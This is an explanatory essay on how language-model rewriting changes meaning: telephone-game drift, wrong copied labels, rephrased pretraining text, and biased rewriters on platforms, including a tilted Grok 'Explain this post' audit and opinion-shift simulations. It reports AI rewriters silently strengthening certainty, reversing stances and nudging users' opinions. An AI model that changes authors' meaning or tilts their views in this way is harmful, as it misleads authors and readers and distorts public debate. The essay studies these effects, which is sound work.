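People often reuse rewrites as input or training data. A student may ask a chat model to polish a paragraph it polished yesterday, and a developer may train one model on another's rewrites. Without the original, nobody can check what the first rewrite changed. Comparing each version only with the one before it doesn't help much, as the eleven rounds of appropriateness editing showed.

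### Passing a text along a chain

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) adapts an experiment from research on human culture, in which each person retells what the previous person told them. A language model rewrote or continued one of 20 human-written texts, then a fresh copy of the model did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers ran five such chains per text with each of six models and each of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At every step they measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

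These properties tended to drift towards a level that depended on the model and the instruction, which the researchers call an attractor. To locate it, they fitted a line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

end = *I* + *s* · start.

If each chain starts with the final text of the previous one, and *s* is between −1 and 1, the value converges to *I* / (1 − *s*). The strength of the pull toward this value is 1 − *s*. For example, if positivity is scored from −1 to 1, with *I* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5, it converges to 0.2. A cheerful text at 0.8 moves to 0.5 after one chain and 0.35 after two, while a gloomy text at −0.6 moves to −0.2 and then to 0.

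Rephrasing had the weakest attractors and continuing the text had the strongest, so an instruction to keep the meaning seems to help. Attractors were strongest for toxicity, which soon fell to almost zero whatever the starting text, whereas rephrasing largely preserved positivity. Results after one step did not reliably predict later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's was much less toxic.

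None of these properties shows whether a text still makes the same claims. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, came closer to measuring this by splitting each new version into single facts and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. The resulting score reflects altered and added facts but can miss omissions. A version that drops half the facts and reports the rest correctly can still get full marks.

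In the main experiments, small Llama and Mistral models translated texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation through Thai, the car was damaged rather than written off. After ten, a bus had received the fine, now in dollars, and after 100, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation. Facts disappeared much more slowly with French. In the hardest setting, which combined two models and four other languages, the original text supported only about 5% of the facts in the output after ten rounds.

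Mohamed and colleagues also ran rephrasing chains on 30 news articles. The wording quickly moved away from the original. The articles lost facts more steadily, and this loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

Whether repeated rewriting keeps producing new wording depends mostly on how the model picks its words. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most probable next token, it usually soon began to repeat itself. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models sampled at random, they kept producing new sentences for much longer.

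A chain of rewrites can settle on a sentence that differs from the original. Given the same sentence, Llama 3.1 8B ended up alternating between two versions, one in which a story "commences" with a prologue and one in which a narrative "begins" with one. Both versions lack the original's "we" and add the claim that what has the prologue is a story.

There is a mathematical reason for this. Each step sees only the previous text, so it can't use anything that an earlier step removed. Let *X* and *Y* be the probability distributions over rewrites of two different originals, and let *P* be one more round of rewriting. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them then obeys

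*D*(*XP* ‖ *YP*) ≤ *D*(*X* ‖ *Y*).

Another round of rewriting can never make it easier to tell which original a claim came from. Suppose one round turns both "Phone radiation may cause cancer" and "Phone radiation causes cancer" into the second sentence. A later round might insert "may", but it would do so equally often whichever sentence was the original.

Repeated paraphrasing can change how certain a claim sounds within a few rounds. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports five times in a row. Most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first round. The radiology sentences kept getting more certain, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the share that was more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The share that became less certain hardly changed. One possible reason is that the radiology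 sentences had more markers of uncertainty to remove, with 4.84 per 100 words against 1.54 in the scientific findings.

If each round strengthened 20% of the sentences not yet strengthened, and none changed back, the share after five rounds would be 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. The actual figure of 40% suggests that some sentences are less likely to be strengthened or later change back. Paraphrasing the original each time would presumably have kept the share at about 20%.

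Evidence conflicts on whether more predictable output slows the drift. In Mohamed and colleagues' translations through French, a temperature close to zero (which makes the model nearly always choose the most probable token) led to the loss of a few facts in the first two rounds and hardly any after that. At a temperature of 1, the losses continued. Yet Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable token made single rewrites change certainty more often, mostly upwards. These results can both be right, because a low temperature keeps random errors from accumulating but also ties the model to its most probable wording, which may be the confident one. A stricter prompt preserved more facts in the translation chains, so it is probably the better thing to try first.

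Most of these models are small, and several are obsolete. Current models may well drift more slowly, but they can't recover a "may" that is no longer in the text either.

### How a copied label becomes wrong

People have to read claims to label them, but a model can rewrite claims quickly. One way to get more training data is to have a model rewrite claims that people have already labelled for stance and quality, copy the labels and train on both versions. However, rewriting can change a claim's stance, which makes the copied stance label wrong. The made-up examples below show how this can happen with claims about the proposition "We should ban zoos".

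| Original | Human label | Rewrite | Copied label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some zoos help endangered species survive | Disagree | Certain zoos help to keep endangered species alive | Disagree | Disagree |
| Some zoos help endangered species survive | Disagree | Zoos are vital to the survival of endangered species | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
| Sure, tigers just love concrete | Agree | Tigers thrive in modern enclosures | Agree | Disagree |

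The label copied to the second rewrite is wrong only if labels record the strength of a stance as well as whether it is "for" or "against". The third rewrite misses the sarcasm, so its copied label is wrong for any stance classifier.

But the developer shouldn't copy quality labels even when the rewrite is perfectly faithful, because the rewrite was meant to change the claim's quality.

Wrong labels do less harm if they are random, since they partly cancel out. But rewriters tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 12B reversed the stance of 60.8% of posts against feminism, but only 0.4% of those in favour. Suppose a developer used it to rewrite 1,000 posts from each side, then trained a classifier on the rewrites with their original labels. Of the 1,604 rewrites that now read as supporting feminism, 608 (38%) would be labelled "against". With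 the better gpt-5.6-luna, the figure would be 16%. These figures are rough because the study's stance classifiers also make mistakes.

### What "rewrite better" teaches

Developers can also train a reward model on pairs, with the original marked as worse and the rewrite as better. A common method fits a score *r* so that

P(rewrite is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(rewrite) − *r*(original)))).

Any trait more common in rewrites than in originals will tend to raise the score. When the five models in Belem and colleagues' study rewrote scientific findings as news, an average of 39.7% of the findings became more certain and 24.6% became less certain. With pairs like these, greater certainty would tend to raise the score.

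Suppose the reward model could use only certainty, and gave the more certain version *w* extra points. The best fit would make 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>) equal to 397/643, or 0.62, so *w* would be about 0.48. The model would have learned to treat certainty as a mark of quality, although nobody had judged it to be one. A real reward model can also use better clues, such as corrected grammar, but nothing in this training would discourage it from using certainty too. A reward model can learn to favor added detail in the same way. Similarly, the classifier trained on ClaimRev learned from pairs in which the later version was usually longer.

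Telling the rewriter to preserve certainty may remove this particular lesson. In Belem and colleagues' paraphrases of scientific findings, that instruction left increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced. But many individual paraphrases still changed the certainty, so stance labels copied from the original claims could still be wrong.

If the reward model trains the next rewriter, that rewriter will probably produce more confident claims, which become the "better" half of the next set of pairs. This loop is plausible, but none of the experiments here ran it on debate claims.

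### Datasets of rewritten arguments

The dataset in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) shows why copying labels is risky. It contains 2,697 pairs of short texts and rewrites. The originals came from news, clickbait, US presidential debates, requests for donations and a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral made half of the originals more persuasive and half less persuasive, at a similar length.

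The labels came from three people rather than from the instruction. They judged which text in each pair used more persuasive language, and whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy. Their agreement was good for such a subjective task, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61.

When the instruction was to be less persuasive, the majority of annotators nearly always agreed that the rewrite was less persuasive. Agreement was lower for "more persuasive", and for the Reddit arguments it was no better than chance. The copied label "rewrite more persuasive" would have been practically useless for these arguments, which are among the closest in the dataset to debate claims. Pauli and colleagues suggest that jargon made the Reddit arguments harder for both the models and the annotators.

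The new labels cover only persuasiveness. Pauli and colleagues treat persuasiveness as a matter of style, and they say they didn't analyse whether the rewrites contain fabricated content. A rewrite with an invented statistic could therefore be a valid example of more persuasive language. That is fine for studying style, but a developer who used the pairs to reward a claim rewriter would first need to check that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

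They also found that the role given to a model can change its rewrites. When Llama 3 was told to paraphrase persuasive texts as a "helpful assistant", it made them less persuasive on average. When it was given the same instruction as a journalist for a tabloid magazine, it tended to make them more persuasive. Developers who assign different roles to get varied training data may therefore also change how persuasive the texts are.

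Rewriting seems to preserve meaning better in longer texts. *PeerReveal* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare 1,810 AI-rewritten peer reviews with the human originals, and found that 91.2% were faithful and 99.4% kept the reviewer's stance. Most of the unfaithful ones dropped a detail such as a citation. A review usually gives its verdict in several ways, so a rewriter can drop one hedge without reversing the verdict, but a one-sentence claim states its point only once. Claude may also have missed small changes, as the judges in Kaliutau's audit did.

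Very large datasets are harder to check. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a check of 91,953 rewritten abstracts. For every rewrite, software computed the embedding similarity, the share of numbers and of capitalised words that were kept, and the change in length. Two people then examined 80 rewrites. The rewrites stayed close to the originals but lost some numbers and names, and the extent of the loss varied by model.

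This is a sensible way to find serious damage, which was its stated aim. It isn't designed to catch "may" becoming "will", because none of the four measures covers hedges. If a fault affects 1% of rewrites, a random sample of 80 will miss it about 45% of the time.

### Rephrased text for pretraining

Developers also rewrite text on a much larger scale for pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Good human text is running short, and repeating the same text brings diminishing returns. Rephrasing lets a model train on the same content in new words.

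Training on rephrased text can improve a model's factual accuracy. The Kimi Team's technical report on its language model, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares three ways of training an early version on the same knowledge, using a test of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave an accuracy of 23.8%. Ten passes over one rephrased version gave 27.4%, and a single pass over ten rephrasings gave 28.9%.

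The Kimi Team prompted a model to rephrase texts in various styles and perspectives. The team split long documents into pieces and rewrote them in order, with the earlier pieces as context. A fidelity check then compared the "semantic alignment" of each passage with its source. The team's description gives no error or rejection rate, so readers can't tell how much drift the check let through. If the check relied on embedding similarity, it would have missed many changes in certainty. The team lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the open problems with rephrased data.

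Yu and Xiong (2026) report error rates in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They used reinforcement learning to train one model to rephrase web text and another to reformat it, for example as questions and answers. The reward combined quality, faithfulness and usefulness to the model in training. A rephrased text counted as faithful only if its BERTScore was at least 0.65, a judge approved its structure, and it was no more than 1.25 times as long as the original. A small judge model decided whether reformatted text was faithful.

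They then pretrained a model with 400 million parameters on limited human text plus the rewrites. The last column shows how much each method closed the gap between repeating the limited human text and having plenty of fresh human text.

| Training text | Reformatted texts judged faithful | Average accuracy on nine tests | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited human text, repeated | – | 46.8% | 0% |
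| With rewrites, no faithfulness reward | 55.0% | 48.5% | 39% |
| With rewrites, full reward | 96.1% | 50.3% | 79% |
| Plenty of fresh human text | – | 51.2% | 100% |

With larger models of 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, the fully rewarded rewrites did slightly better than fresh human text, which is a strong argument for rephrasing.

The middle rows are the closest these studies come to measuring how unfaithful rewrites affect a model trained on them. Dropping the faithfulness reward halved the benefit, but even the less faithful rewrites were better than repetition. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 38.8% to 32.0%, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose very slightly, so the loss doesn't seem to be simply a result of false facts producing wrong answers. Without the faithfulness reward, the rewrites could also differ in structure and length, so some of the loss may be unrelated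 to changes in meaning.

The 96.1% is probably too high, since the judge that produced it had also supplied the training reward. In an independent comparison of named entities, 76% of the trained system's reformatted texts had a recall above 80%, compared with 62% of the untrained model's. That gap is smaller than the one the judge found, which was 96.1% to 34.8%.

Some developers rely on instructions to preserve the original's content. The prompt in *RePro* (2025), a forerunner of Yu and Xiong's system, forbids adding "assumptions, or claims not found in the original". Its list of things to preserve includes technical terms, facts, reasoning and examples, but not the original's degree of certainty.

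The choice of rewriting model can matter as much as the prompt. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, rephrased French medical web pages to train models that learn by filling in masked words. Such models usually go over the same text many times, which would repeat any invented fact, so the prompt prohibited inventing medical facts, values or entities. The rewriter also skipped pages with little medical content, where it might have made things up. On a relative scale from 0 to 100, text rephrased by Qwen3.5 35B scored 97.6, the original text scored 50.4, and text rephrased by GPT-OSS 120B with the same recipe scored 2.4. Huang and colleagues got their largest gain by mixing rephrased text with carefully filtered original text.

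These results don't show how much harm drifted debate claims would do. Pretraining spreads errors over an enormous amount of text, whereas a stance classifier may learn from only a few thousand claims, and a wrong label directly trains it to give the wrong answer. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. A simple experiment would train one classifier on human-written claims alone, one on those claims plus rewrites with copied labels, and one on the same rewrites with new labels. Testing all three on new claims written and labelled by people would show how much the copied labels reduce accuracy.

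### Rules for reusing rewrites

Until someone does this, a few easy precautions make sense. The chain experiments support the first, and Pauli and colleagues' labels support the third. The others follow from how the errors arise.

1. **Always rewrite from the original.** To get ten versions of a claim, make ten separate rewrites of the author's text. If the author accepts a change in meaning, the accepted version becomes the new original.
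2. **Keep the original beside the rewrite**, along with the model and prompt that produced it. If one prompt turns out to delete hedges, the developer can then find and remove everything it produced.
3. **Relabel after rewriting.** Whoever does this shouldn't see the old label. A disagreement between the two is a useful warning that the meaning may have changed, though it can also expose a mistake in the old label.
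4. **Read a random sample from each label and each source.** An overall sample could easily miss a rewriter that reverses posts on only one side of one topic. As with planted changes, showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 rewrites without an error.
5. **Keep a claim and all its rewrites on the same side of the split between training and test data.** Otherwise the classifier is partly tested on claims it has already seen in other words, and its score will be too high.
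6. **Don't assume that the rewrite is the better half of a pair.** Ask people to compare the two, and leave out pairs in which the meaning has changed. A developer could also add pairs in which the only difference is an unsupported increase in certainty, with the more certain version marked as worse.

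## Putting a rewriter in front of people

When Skitalinskaya and colleagues published the first claim optimisation system, they described two ways a company could misuse it. One was a politically biased word processor whose changes users might see only after exporting or printing the text. The other was a social media platform or review site that alters posts to increase engagement or revenue. They thought this fairly unlikely, because they expected online communities to notice quickly and because a company would have to adapt the system considerably to get good enough rewrites.

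A company can now get good enough rewrites by steering an existing chat model with one sentence about its political leaning, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Gemma. The remaining protection is that people would notice, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

### Do people notice?

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs on political propositions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on the participant's numerical rating of agreement, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those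 they said it reflected their opinion better.

Other people then rated both paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. The distortions were smaller, but still clear, when the model only improved or rewrote a finished paragraph, the condition closest to claim optimisation.

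The writers may not have overlooked anything. The study compares the impression made by the AI version with that made by the writer's own paragraph, which may have understated the writer's view. Someone who feels strongly but writes timidly could reasonably find the AI version more accurate. Still, the experiment shows that people can approve a version that makes them look more extreme, even when they have both texts and are explicitly asked to correct the new one.

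The misuse scenario involves deliberate bias, which a Cornell University team tested in two experiments with over 2,500 participants. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the experiments, which were published in March 2026. People wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some got autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one side. Afterwards, people who had seen the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. Roughly three-quarters of those who got the suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

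Even people who accepted none of the suggestions changed their views. This makes an author's approval weaker evidence that a rewrite is faithful, because reading the rewrite may have changed the author's mind. For example, an author who wrote "may cause" might see "causes" in the rewrite, come to believe it, and honestly confirm that the new version is right.

Warning people about the AI's effects didn't help. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, says they told people before and after writing that the AI was biased, and "nothing helped". AIhub (2023) reported that most participants in an earlier experiment by Naaman's group hadn't noticed the bias. Röttger and colleagues tried a more specific warning on a new group of writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make political opinions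 seem more extreme. The notice had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

In Saumure and Meyer's *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, participants wrote an opinionated message and then saw a ChatGPT revision that was either more positive or more negative. They accepted the positive revisions more readily, and those who had started with a negative opinion were easier to sway. Rewriters often make text more positive. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI help made writers seem friendlier, more optimistic and less angry. Models are therefore likely to soften complaints, and authors are likely to accept the change.

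These experiments tested individuals, whereas Skitalinskaya and colleagues were counting on communities, in which one alert user can warn everyone else. That probably works for crude changes, such as a rewrite that makes a post support the other side. A slight tilt is much harder to spot, because each user sees only a few edits and any one of them could be an ordinary mistake. Suppose 55% of a platform's changes in meaning favour one side and 45% the other. That split would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only after about 385 independent changes, which the platform has but an individual user doesn't.

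For more than two years, LinkedIn had a tool for improving posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reported in July that the company was replacing it with a proofreader that doesn't change the user's voice. LinkedIn announced this as part of a campaign against low-quality AI content. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested other models on the same kind of task, so their results don't show whether LinkedIn's tool was biased.

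### How small edits add up

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what could happen if one AI system edited the posts of a whole social network. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). The system turns an opinion *x* into a post that expresses

*y* = *m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · *ν*.

Here *ν* is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral and leaves unchanged, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the author's opinion keeps. With *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.60, an author with an opinion of 0.30 appears to have one of 0.33.

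People then read each other's edited posts and update their opinions:

*x*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = *λ* · *x*<sub>i</sub>(0) + (1 − *λ*) · Σ<sub>j</sub> *W*<sub>ij</sub> · *y*<sub>j</sub>(*t*).

The stubbornness *λ* is the weight people give to their initial opinion. *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the influence of person *j* on person *i*, and the influences on each person add up to 1. Without the AI's edits, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model of social influence from 1990.

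The result is easy to work out if everyone starts with the same opinion *x*<sub>0</sub> and is equally stubborn. Everyone then reads posts that express the same opinion, so they all stay in agreement and the shape of the network doesn't matter. At equilibrium, another round leaves the shared opinion *x̃* unchanged:

*x̃* = *λ* · *x*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *λ*) · (*m* · *x̃* + (1 − *m*) · *ν*).

Moving the terms with *x̃* to one side gives

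*x̃* = ( *λ* · *x*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*) · *ν* ) / ( 1 − *m*(1 − *λ*) ).

The table follows a group that starts at 0.30, with *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.60 as before.

| Round | *λ* = 0.3 | *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.321 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 0.351 | 0.393 |
| 10 | 0.356 | 0.425 |
| Equilibrium | 0.357 | 0.442 |

Without the AI, the group would stay at 0.30. A single edit moves a post by 0.03, but the group's opinion moves by 0.057 if people are fairly stubborn and by 0.142 if they aren't, because the AI pushes in the same direction every round and only people's attachment to their original opinions holds them back. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion who influences everyone.

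The final shift is the effect of a single edit multiplied by

(1 − *λ*) / (1 − *m*(1 − *λ*)),

which is 1.9 for *λ* = 0.3 and 4.7 for *λ* = 0.1. The same formula holds for the average opinion of a group that starts out divided, as long as everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them. With *m* = 0.9, the network amplifies the bias only if *λ* is below about 0.47. More stubborn people dampen it.

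The model makes strong assumptions. The AI edits every post in the same way, authors never correct it, and readers take the edited post for the author's real opinion. Nothing outside the network, such as the news, affects anyone.

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users. Only some users had AI edit their posts, users varied in stubbornness, and the researchers estimated the effect of an edit from Gemma's actual rewrites instead of assuming it was linear. On abortion, where Gemma's edits leaned in favour, the average opinion moved further in favour as more people used the AI. When 60% used it, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average bias of a single edit. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the minority. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar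 results.

A high multiple can still mean a small shift if the bias of a single edit is close to zero. A more serious problem is that the simulations treat a post's stance score as its author's apparent opinion. That score also rises when a supportive post only becomes clearer or warmer, so some of the simulated change in opinion may come from a change in style.

None of these studies measured the effect of rewriting on a live platform, but Röttger and colleagues did test how AI-written text affects readers' opinions. They had 7,996 people rate their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had most changed the impression the writer made, and was not significant where it had changed that impression little. Distorted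 posts can therefore move readers, at least immediately after they read them.

### A single guideline on X

A platform can also influence how people read a post without editing it. X's "Explain this post" button gives users background from Grok, the company's AI model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature using the prompt that X had published. They asked Grok to explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, with three statements per explanation, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then classified each statement as for abortion, against it or neutral.

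For the pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For the pro-life posts, most of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. In the researchers' statistical model, Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points.

X's prompt has four guidelines for a good response, and the researchers removed them one at a time. The imbalance came mostly from the third, which asks for truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Including it increased the imbalance by about 20 points. Without it, the remaining imbalance was not statistically significant.

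The audit covers one topic and uses posts from 2016, so it can't show how the feature treats current debates. It does suggest that a small change by a platform can tilt what its users read. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and X may not have intended this effect. Someone reading the prompt could hardly have predicted which side it would favour, so publishing a prompt isn't enough without testing it.

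### Safeguards at the point of use

Tools can offer changes as separate suggestions, as Ziegenbein and colleagues' system does. An author can then accept a corrected comma and reject a new "always". Software can also extract the individual changes from a finished rewrite, but these are often scattered and depend on one another, so accepting only some of them can break a sentence. Hired raters found that the suggestions from Ziegenbein and colleagues' system stayed close to the original, but the study didn't test whether authors reject suggestions that change their meaning. Authors would have a lot to check, since the trained model made about eight suggestions per argument and GPT-5 made about twelve with the same prompt.

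A simpler option is to show the author both versions. *LLMediator* (2023), a system for resolving disputes online, uses GPT-4 to rephrase inflammatory messages. Its designers considered sending the new version automatically, but worried that inaccuracies would cause misunderstandings and that people would resent not being able to express themselves freely. Instead, the system shows the sender the softened message and lets them choose which version to send. This is better than replacing the message, but the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also chose between two texts and usually picked the one that distorted their views. Highlighting the changed words might work better because the author wouldn't have to search for them, but none of these experiments tested it.

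A tool could also ask the author to confirm each changed commitment, with a question such as "You wrote 'often', but the new version has 'always'. Is that what you mean?" The failed warnings are weak evidence against this idea, because they described a general tendency and left people to find the problem themselves. False alarms are a bigger concern. Suppose 20 of 100 rewrites make a claim more certain, and the tool, like Belem and colleagues' judge, catches 91% of such changes and flags 13% of unchanged pairs. It would ask roughly 29 questions, 10 of them unnecessary. Authors who get too many pointless questions may start clicking "yes" without reading.

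Asking individual authors can't reveal a slight tilt across thousands of posts, so companies should also test for the direction of change and publish the results. A good starting point is Tsirtsis and colleagues' editing experiment. A company would rewrite equal numbers of posts from both sides of an issue, then report the average shift and how many posts changed sides. It should run the same test on posts polished by human editors, to separate opinion from tone, and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. The audit of X shows that outsiders can also run such tests if the company publishes its prompt. There is less evidence that publishing the results would make a company fix the problem.

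Röttger and colleagues found a partial fix for one kind of bias, in which AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme. Without any safeguard, the effect in this experiment was 7.4 points. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced it to 6.2 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The researchers then had the model write several versions and used reward models to pick the one whose stance seemed closest to the writer's own text, which reduced the effect to 3.4 points. This method resembles the first claim optimisation system, but selects for fidelity instead of quality.

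But writers liked the more faithful versions less. They preferred the AI's text to their own 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because those versions also made them seem less confident and less clear. A company that wants people to use its rewriter therefore has a commercial reason not to adopt the fix.

Disclosure is meant for readers rather than authors. The readers in Röttger and colleagues' study didn't know that AI had written some of the paragraphs, and they might have judged the writers differently if they had. But readers can't tell from an "edited with AI" label what the author originally wrote or which way the edit shifted it. A link to the original would let them see both, if the author agreed to share it.

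### What EU law covers

EU law deals with disclosure more directly than with bias. The main transparency rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) explains them. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Commission published the guidelines on July 20, 2026, less than two weeks before the article took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, but they should influence how national authorities enforce the rules.

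Companies that provide AI systems must mark generated text in a way that software can detect. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes an exception for systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. Another firm, William Fry, summarises the guidelines as exempting grammar correction but requiring a mark on any paraphrase that changes meaning, style or structure. Most claim rewriters would presumably have to mark their output, since they are supposed to improve style. A grammar checker might not, although models sometimes change a text's meaning even when the user asks only for grammar corrections.

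A separate rule requires anyone who publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to disclose this if the text is meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. Disclosure isn't required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Röttger and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this exception, because their writers reviewed the AI's text and usually left it unchanged.

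Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biased editing is "still legal" in the EU. Their paper describes the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date for Article 50, but most of the argument concerns other rules:

- Providers of general-purpose models have to document their testing, but it's unclear whether they have to test for biased editing.
- Providers of the largest models also have to assess systemic risks, which probably don't include a tilt in edited posts.
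- The rules for high-risk systems cover AI intended to influence elections or voting. A writing tool has a different intended purpose, even if it does affect opinions.
- Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and freedom of expression. It isn't clear that a judge would count biased edits, and the researchers doubt that the EU could enforce the rules against large US companies.

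The last of these points is the most open to dispute. Tsirtsis and colleagues reason that biased edits don't seem to be a human rights violation or disinformation, which has to be false or misleading. But the Act lists negative effects on civic discourse as a separate risk, and a platform could harm civic discourse by tilting its users' posts without adding anything false. A regulator would still need evidence of real effects, and simulations alone probably wouldn't be enough.

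The paper's introduction says that existing legislation "may be insufficient", while its discussion calls it "powerless". The University of Oxford announced the study under the title *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, which gives only the firmer version. Someone who read only the announcement would miss how much depends on future court decisions.

### When a better tone suppresses an argument

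Even a rewriter with no political tilt can favour some ways of arguing over others. Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that people could use tools like theirs for censorship or "tone policing". Their model learned what counts as appropriate from one set of labelled arguments, and other cultures and communities may have different standards. The model could suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of speaking, and do the most harm to marginalised groups whose style differs from the norm in the data.

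Changing the tone of a message can also change its meaning. Suppose a tenant writes, "We are freezing while you count our rent", and a rewriter suggests, "Residents have concerns about the heating". The new version drops the accusation against the landlord, which was the point of the message. A similarity test may not catch this loss. In Ziegenbein and colleagues' study, about 95% of the trained model's edits aimed at excessive or deceptive emotion passed its similarity test, about the same as for edits that fixed unclear reasoning.

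But some people gain from a change of tone. A rewrite may save a post that a moderator would otherwise delete. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI assistance helped most where the original writing was weakest. It made the writers who had seemed least confident seem 18.3 points more confident, compared with 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. It also made readers more likely to take the writer for a native English speaker, so someone arguing in a second language may get a fairer hearing.

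A rewriter's effect depends heavily on whether authors can refuse its suggestions without penalty. If a platform hides or demotes posts that its classifier labels inappropriate, people have to write in a style the classifier accepts to be heard. Ziegenbein and colleagues recommend that people always be able to accept, reject or modify the edits. This protects authors who want to stay blunt, but blunt arguments may still become less common. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study were free to change anything, yet readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike than the human-written ones on 22 of 29 measures.
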